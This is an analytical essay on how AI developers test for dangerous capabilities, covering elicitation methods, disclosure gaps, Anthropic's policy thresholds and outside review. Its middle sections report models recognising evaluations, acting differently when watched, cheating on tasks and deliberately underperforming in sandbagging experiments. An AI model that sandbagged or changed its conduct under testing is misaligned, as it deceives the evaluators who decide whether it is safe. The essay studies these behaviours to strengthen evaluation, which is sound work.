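Describing a model as having few or no safeguards guarantees little about how often it refuses requests. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" model without stating how often it refused. Meta described some tests as "without guardrails", although the models still declined some requests. OpenAI's report on o1 was better because it gave results both with and without safeguards. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, perhaps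 because they had no access to other versions. METR had fuller access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026.

Fine-tuning goes further, because it can improve how a model approaches a task it was already willing to try. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary Llama model on a single correct answer, and its score on a set of reasoning tasks rose by 10 points. Training on an example from a programming test produced the same gain on the reasoning tasks, so the model probably learned more about how to present its work than about the subject. A developer that skips fine-tuning could underestimate a model by a similar amount, and anyone with the weights and one good example could train it to reach the higher score.

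### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge the claim about effort only if developers say what they tried. The Future of Life Institute compared the safety reports of eight companies. For five of them, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it found no mention of elicitation methods at all. The other three reported the following:

| Method | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
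|---|---|---|---|
| More computation or repeated attempts | Weapons, cyber and alignment tests | Cyber tests (12 attempts) and AI self-improvement tests | Cyber tests (10 to 50 attempts), deception tests (50 retries) and AI research tests |
| Scaffolds | Cyber tests | Used, but the report doesn't specify where | Cyber, AI research and deception tests |
| Tools | Weapons and cyber tests | Cyber tests | Cyber tests |
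| Improved prompts | Weapons tests, after studying failures | Used, but the report doesn't specify where | Weapons and cyber tests |
| Helpful-only version | Weapons tests | Used, but the report doesn't specify where | None listed |

The five blanks leave readers with no reason to believe that a low score reflects the model's limits, though those developers may have done work that they didn't publish. OpenAI's entry has a milder form of the same problem. If a report says that its testers used a helpful-only version "where relevant", readers can't tell whether they used it for the biology test.

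The comparison also records which methods a company used but not how well it used them. A scaffold can be excellent or barely functional, and "repeated attempts" could mean three or three hundred. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the table describes how companies reported their tests in late 2025 rather than their current tests.

Even a developer with a detailed policy can miss simple steps. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in a review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, or best-of-N sampling, which takes the best of several answers. Anthropic believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically. It also reported finishing one round of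 evaluations three days late so that its teams could improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic was probably right about the risk, since its models in 2024 were much weaker than today's. But it did not support that judgement by publishing scores with and without the missing techniques. A developer that discovers such a gap can usually measure the effect instead of estimating it, because adding best-of-N sampling to an automatically graded test takes little more than running the test again.

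### When everyone can try

Users will put far more total effort into a released model than any test team could. Suppose a test team has a 1 per cent chance of finding a prompt or scaffold that brings out a dangerous skill. If 500 groups, each as able as the test team, try independently after release, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. The successful group can then post its method online, where attackers who could never have found it themselves can copy it. On this view, a developer that aims to match the effort of a single attacker has the wrong target, because every attacker can use what the others discover.

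The usual reply is that testers can have advantages that users lack. They can remove refusals, fine-tune the model on the exact task, allow it a larger budget than a customer would pay for, and tell it when its answer is right. The effect of feedback on Humanity's Last Exam scores shows how large such an advantage can be. If a model still fails with all these advantages, users without them would need to make up the difference with better prompts and scaffolds alone to succeed.

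This reply is good only if people can reach the model solely through the developer's service and the testers had the advantages. A team that spends two weeks testing the public version has none of them. The advantages also have to address what limits the model. Removing refusals doesn't help much if the model fails because its scaffold loses track of a long task, and users may well build a better scaffold within months.

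A developer can check how much the testers' advantages help by giving an older, widely used model to testers who know only what was known at its release, then comparing their best score with what users eventually achieved. If the testers' version did better, the advantages were large enough in that case. If users did better, the difference is a first estimate of the margin needed for the next model.

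### Models that recognise a test

So far the argument has assumed that the model does its best. But a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Recognition alone does not lower a score, because the model might instead try harder or cheat.

Recent models are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. They scored each model by how often it would rank a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the models scored between 76 and 89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

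These figures come from asking models directly, so they don't measure how often a model considers the question unprompted. A poor choice of questions could also lower a score by up to 8 points, and the models' judgements depended partly on which company's model had written the transcript.

Developers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent by the end. In 2026, Anthropic reported significantly more such remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

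A model's written reasoning doesn't always show when it suspects a test, though. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Researchers can look for unwritten suspicions in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. Of individual conversation turns, 6.5 per cent had signs of awareness only in the activations, 0.8 per cent only in the text and 0.3 per cent in both. Someone reading only the text would have found about one in seven of these turns. A further 9.4 per cent of turns were unclear.

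### Whether recognition changes what a model does

The effects of test awareness on behaviour are harder to establish, and most of the evidence concerns conduct rather than skill. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, the effects appeared modest. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became slightly more willing to cooperate with misuse, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave better when it suspects a test, or that suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same thing would happen in real use. thezvi thought it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right.

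OpenAI found a larger effect, in which models unexpectedly did worse when tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a model working on a long task would respect a warning it came across. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

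Models' beliefs about the purpose of the test mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Models that correctly guessed they should respect warnings did so 61.3 per cent of the time. Those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the task often ignored the warning, and succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. When Hsu and Arnesen tested this directly, telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Their test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and they studied only six models.

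A small experiment suggests that the next generation may react more strongly. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53. The experiment took a few days and covered one kind of task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line both announced a test and hinted at what it measured.

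None of these studies found a model hiding a dangerous skill, but they suggest that a model can score badly without trying to deceive, because it misinterprets what the testers want. For example, it might treat a biology test as a check on whether it will refuse. Testers can guard against this by stating the purpose plainly, trying several descriptions of the test and reporting how much the score changes. If the score jumps when the model is told that the testers want its best work, the original result understated its ability.

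Making the test more realistic is a less dependable remedy. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, even if the developer built it from real conversations.

### Recovering a hidden skill

To test whether elicitation works on a model that holds back, researchers need one they know is holding back. They usually train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They use the password to confirm that the model still has the skill, then try to recover the skill without the password.

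Early results were encouraging. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that a 2024 study of password-locked models largely recovered the hidden skill through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on such models, and fine-tuning was generally the most effective.

AISI then made the exercise adversarial, in a contest Taylor and colleagues described in December 2025. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify the underperformers. The second team first worked for 160 hours without being allowed to train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't underperforming. With 80 more hours and permission to train, it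 classified two correctly.

Recovering the skill proved much easier than deciding which models were holding back. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of both underperforming models. The team had run out of time to set up training for hacking tasks, so it missed the model that underperformed on them. When the researchers ran this training afterwards, that model's hacking score rose by 35 points.

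This helps inability arguments, because a developer needs to know how well the model does after training, not prove that it was sandbagging. The honest models' scores sometimes rose too, by 10 points in one case, which made them hard to tell from the sandbagging models. For a developer worried about attackers who can fine-tune, those 10 points count as ability even though the model was honest.

Training can also raise a model's score by more than its hidden ability accounts for. The password raised the second model's hacking score by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35. A developer that treats the whole gain from training as hidden ability may overestimate what an attacker could get from the model without fine-tuning it, but overestimating is safer than underestimating in an inability argument.

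Prompting did not reliably reveal hidden skills. Training the models not to refuse removed almost all refusals but lowered their scores on most tasks. Earlier studies had recovered hidden skills with this kind of training, possibly because their training examples were closer to the tests. Training on one kind of task did not reliably reveal a skill hidden in another. Testing a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse, therefore does not protect against sandbagging, and a developer should fine-tune on each kind of task it tests.

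Reinforcement learning is also less dependable than it looked in 2024. Jang and colleagues found that it failed to recover the hidden skill in some of their test models, while fine-tuning on correct examples succeeded. Developers often prefer reinforcement learning for dangerous tasks because it requires only a way to grade the results, not worked solutions.

These experiments don't guarantee that the method will work on other models. Two recoveries out of two do not rule out a method that works only 22 per cent of the time, which would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding twice in a row (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Taylor and colleagues built both underperforming models from the same Llama model and used tests with clear right answers. They also caution that a model trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than one that holds back for its own reasons.

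### What a report has to show

A report has to identify the attackers it has in mind and state what each can do before it can treat the testers' failure to elicit a capability as evidence that the model lacks it. For each test, it should list the methods the testers used, the number of attempts, the token limits and how often the model still refused. If an attacker has a method that the testers didn't use, the report needs to explain why that method wouldn't help, preferably with a measurement from a similar model.

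It should also show how scores change with the budget. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and that it solves 12 per cent with 2.5 million tokens, 20 per cent with 10 million and 29 per cent with 50 million. The gain is about 4 points per doubling. Another 4.3 doublings would reach a billion tokens, which one recent model used on a programming test called MirrorCode, and would raise the score to about 46 per cent. At the highest cost AISI saw for a run of up to 50 million tokens, a billion would cost around $1,200, which many attackers could afford. If fine-tuning added another 10 points, the model would reach 56 per cent. A report that gave only the 12 per cent would make the model look very safe, when its estimated full ability is 4 points below the danger threshold and that estimate rests on an extrapolation.

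The elicitation procedure needs a positive control. The developer can take a model with the skill, train it to hide the skill, and give it to testers who don't know what was done to it. If their normal procedure fails to bring the skill back, then failing to find the skill in the new model is little evidence that it is absent. Success is weaker evidence about the procedure, for the reasons Taylor and colleagues give, but it at least shows that the procedure can recover a skill hidden in one known way. The report should also include the new model's score after fine-tuning on correct examples of each kind of task, and any signs of evaluation awareness in its reasoning and activations.

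For some threats, nobody can supply those correct examples, because the task is too dangerous to write out or no human knows how to do it. Examples from easier tasks might help, but Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit may not carry over to harder ones. The lack of examples matters less if the threat is an amateur using the model and there is no sign that the model holds back, because the amateur has no correct examples either. It matters a great deal if the threat is a capable model acting on its own, because the model could use a skill it already had without examples, but the testers would lack the method that has worked best at revealing such skills.

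## How the argument has fared in developers' reports

Some researchers expected the inability argument to fail early. Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops safety tests, predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". By then, OpenAI's o1-preview had come close to human experts at correcting laboratory protocols, scoring 75 per cent against the experts' 79 or so. Shlegeris's prediction was roughly right for the threat of amateurs making known biological weapons. Developers kept using the argument about other threats for longer, with less and less direct evidence.

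### Known weapons and novel ones

In May 2025, Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was below its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had no proof that the model was above the threshold either. Its policy put the burden of proof on the company, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, was below the threshold and didn't need them.

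By September 2026, Anthropic no longer argued that its strongest models fell below CB-1, the level at which a model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model had reached this level. It used the inability argument only for CB-2, the level at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of it.

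Anthropic had reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5 in June, although it acknowledged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These statements are compatible because CB-2 requires more than significant help. Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, two weeks before publishing the June card, to "better track the threat model of concern". The revision may not have favoured the company. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February version covered only weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the current one also covers weapons that could do as much. Still, a developer that rewords a threshold so close to a decision should report how the model would have fared under the old wording.

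Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, argues mainly by comparison with Mythos 5.1. It reports that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on biology and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This is reasonable for one small step, but the uncertainty in the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5. A developer also cannot repeat the comparison indefinitely. If each of ten models is modestly better than the last, no single comparison will reveal an important change, even though the tenth model may be far ahead of the first.

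Anthropic has more direct evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results of an exercise that gave people 16 hours to complete a demanding research task with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, which is about seven and a half times as long as the participants had, assuming eight-hour days. The corresponding estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

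Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model was below CB-2. No submission had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depended on the model's poor judgement, since the model's speed and knowledge no longer supported it.

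This is a plausible reason to think that the model can't replace a leading specialist, but the exercise may have made the model look less useful than it would be to a real attacker. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic thought might come from its products and tools rather than the model's abilities. A well-funded team could fix such problems, and a specialist on the team might supply the missing judgement. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but doubts that this method will give advance warning of a model crossing that threshold.

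### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's inability argument for cyberattacks failed on 7 August 2026, when the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It designated the model Critical on 1 September. In August, OpenAI had conceded only that the evidence no longer supported placing Astra below Critical, but this was enough to shift the argument from what the model could do to how OpenAI would control it.

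Anthropic has no cyber threshold to rule out, so its system cards make looser claims. It wrote that it saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. The strength of that claim depends on how hard the testers looked. Low scores on related tasks can no longer support it, because Anthropic's strongest models now do too well on them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in one test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Models may have read about some of those flaws in training, which would inflate the score. But an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding new flaws.

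### A threshold for the pace of research

Anthropic gave up the argument about AI research more gradually. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work at the company, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

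Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that a single threshold, close to the higher of the two old ones, replaced both. A model would pass it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to make an affirmative case, once a model passed the lower threshold, that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It therefore never had to decide whether a later model had passed the lower threshold, which it was finding hard to rule out.

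In April, Anthropic clarified that the new threshold meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These informal self-reports are probably exaggerated, but capabilities were improving only about twice as fast as before, so a threshold based on reported productivity would have been met much earlier.

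Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways under the current wording. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The inability argument still works here, and Anthropic reported in November that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close. The second is to "observe or expect" the doubling of pace, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

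No test of a single model can rule out the second route, because it concerns how fast a whole company is progressing. Anthropic had to compare the scores of successive models, including unreleased ones, and estimate how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from extra staff or computing power. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it concluded that leading indicators pointed to progress speeding up by less than a factor of 2.

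METR checked this conclusion using a private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. But 1.97 is only 1.5 per cent below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely.

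METR also spent 11 weeks studying the acceleration and found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how much the estimate changes with the method. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) compares the estimate with figures from Anthropic's recent system cards.

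| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | thezvi |
| A system card for Claude Haiku | About 1.7 | thezvi |
| Private figures in the August Risk Report | 1.97 | Zinner |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
| METR's range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica |
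| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 | Lorica |

If we read METR's 95 per cent interval as a spread of likely values, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is very roughly 40 per cent. The policy's baseline differs somewhat from METR's, so this isn't the probability that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But in the earlier example, a developer needed stronger safeguards if the chance of danger was above 1 per cent. Figures like these are far too uncertain to rule out crossing a threshold by that standard.

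The result also depends on how much of the acceleration has to come from AI. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, so if the total factor is 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, giving a factor of about 1.7, clearly below 2. But the policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and by that standard the relevant figure is 1.9.

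By early November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the policy's wording and METR's public report that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic still didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. thezvi objected that, given METR's findings, the company could not be confident of this.

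The next day, according to Zinner, Anthropic disclosed in a second amendment that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner quotes the filing directly, but the newsletter lists a bot as co-author, so the wording is worth checking against the filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

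The card and the filing are consistent, since the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the card could easily have thought that Anthropic had not reached the threshold. The decision in the filing is based on a forecast, and according to Zinner, Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

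There is still good reason to act on a forecast, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic acknowledged in its November filings that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

### Why Anthropic stopped having to rule thresholds out

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the four-part showing that version 2.2 of its policy had required, nine months before it declared the research threshold met. It explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act too. But the thresholds turned out much more ambiguous than it had expected.

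Biology is its example of this "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. The 2025 wet-lab trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic, in this position, to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. That worked in May 2025 because the company could afford the ASL-3 safeguards and put them in place by itself. Anthropic did not expect to be able to do the same at higher levels. For example, it cited a RAND report that concluded security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Government action had also been slow. Anthropic considered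 defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

Under version 3.0, the company instead assesses overall risk in its Risk Reports, based on what its models can do, who might misuse them and which safeguards are in place. The argument from inability becomes one part of a larger case. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others concern the models' tendencies and how well Anthropic could contain the harm. The seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient", so the company still makes a kind of sufficiency argument for this threat, which takes up about two pages.

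The best argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold. Williams and Freund explain that crossing one could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They consider it better to drop such a promise openly than to keep it and later argue that the extra risk is small. They also welcome the Risk Reports' coverage of models used only inside the company, which can be dangerous before any public release.

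The November determination gives this argument some support. Anthropic declared a threshold met on the basis of a forecast, when METR's central estimate was still slightly below a doubling. It might have been much more reluctant if the declaration had required it to stop. But the declaration appeared in a prospectus, where companies have a legal duty to disclose important risks, so that duty, rather than the new policy, may explain the declaration.

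The declaration was also easier to make because it had few consequences. At this threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety plans that it describes as targets rather than firm commitments. The goals include keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search those records for worrying behaviour by staff or models. thezvi objects that such measures don't address the main danger of automated research, that capabilities could advance faster than anyone can make them safe.

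Anthropic also met the threshold in November 2026, before its target dates for several goals in the original Roadmap. It had thought that automated research might arrive as soon as early 2027, and expected to have achieved most of the goals by then. It aimed to improve internal red-teaming and make progress on the central records by 1 January 2027, and to improve security broadly by July 2027.

Critics also dislike the loss of a fixed rule. The policy recommends that companies make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause catastrophic harm, but Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument. thezvi points out that a company can always convince itself if a release matters enough, and that no Risk Report automatically blocks a release, whatever its conclusion. Reports published every three to six months could also lag well behind models released every two months. Anthropic partly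 deals with this by updating its risk assessment when it releases a significantly more capable model.

Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably as they studied it, but they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risk. They seem to be right, because a failed inability argument led to stronger safeguards by default under version 2.2, while under version 3.0 it leads to a published assessment, after which the company may go ahead. The new approach is more informative but offers less protection against a threat on which the evidence is ambiguous.

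### Results without an explanation

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't show why their evaluation results supported their conclusions. He found that the companies often reported that their models had scored well on tests of dangerous capabilities, then concluded that the models were safe without explaining why.

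One critic's clearest example was OpenAI's report on its o3 model. The company judged that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It reported results from four biology tests. The model matched or outperformed human experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described that test as approaching saturation. These scores don't rule out the capability, and OpenAI didn't explain what other evidence did, or say what result would have changed its conclusion.

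Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in biology and related fields. It mentioned open-ended red-teaming but published scores only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. It reached this conclusion because it judged that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottleneck stages. That is a demanding standard for calling a model dangerous, since inconsistent help could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

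Anthropic had pass marks for many of the tests that separated Sonnet 4 from Opus 4, but mostly didn't explain what the pass marks meant or which tests were decisive. Stein-Perlman considered at least two of the pass marks absurd. Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because both models could be past a threshold.

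Stein-Perlman also found signs that companies had underestimated their models. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had got 0.51 from an older model. Anthropic cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own AI research test, then raised the score to about 0.72 solely by changing the scoring method to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman picked these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common such errors are.

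He asked companies to report their results, explain how they interpreted them and state what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy. Judged by the extracts thezvi quotes, the Mythos 5.2 card does better than the 2025 reports on the first two. Anthropic published results that looked alarming, such as the 15 working days, and named the weaknesses it thought outweighed them. The criticism still seems to hold on the third. thezvi complains that Anthropic needs to make clear what higher number would have put the model past CB-2. Without that threshold, readers can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5 out of 10 would have changed the decision, or whether Anthropic would have found another disqualifying weakness.

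The closest thing to a reply from a developer is Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0, in which the company acknowledged that the science of evaluation can't yet provide decisive answers near a threshold. If so, Anthropic can't be expected to name one score that settles the question, but it could still state in advance which combination of results would make it treat a model as past the threshold. Otherwise the decision remains a matter of gathering data and going by "vibes", as thezvi puts it.

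### Who can check the argument

Outsiders can check a developer's conclusion by testing the model, examining the company's internal evidence, or reading what it publishes. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the firm Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such tests can reveal a skill that the developer missed, but they can't establish how fast a company's research is accelerating, because assessing that requires access to unreleased models and internal records.

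METR had unusually good access for its study of Anthropic. It saw performance data for released and unreleased models and figures on computing power and staffing, and it interviewed about 15 employees. But it could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, though METR could disclose when it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

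Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing evidence of a danger could increase it. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR on the most important points, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

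The review was still worthwhile because it showed outsiders that the private figures came close to a factor of 2, whereas the August Risk Report had said only that the acceleration was below that. METR also thought that the public version understated the acceleration, but it confirmed Anthropic's more important conclusion, that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. A reviewer can therefore reject a developer's claim to be below a threshold and still agree that its models are acceptably safe, particularly when the threshold is meant as an early warning.

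Anthropic's policy required outside review only in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund complained that the company would otherwise be "grading its own homework". Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to review every report. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for management to avoid scrutiny or pick a friendly reviewer.

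The EU Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. It makes exceptions, including for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a company that has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal if Anthropic is right about the shortage of reviewers.

Most people can only read the published reports. STREAM, a standard researchers proposed in 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can judge how rigorous those tests were. A developer that followed the standard would leave fewer of the gaps that Stein-Perlman found. But STREAM covers tests of individual models, so it offers little help with a threshold that depends on a company's forecast of its own progress.
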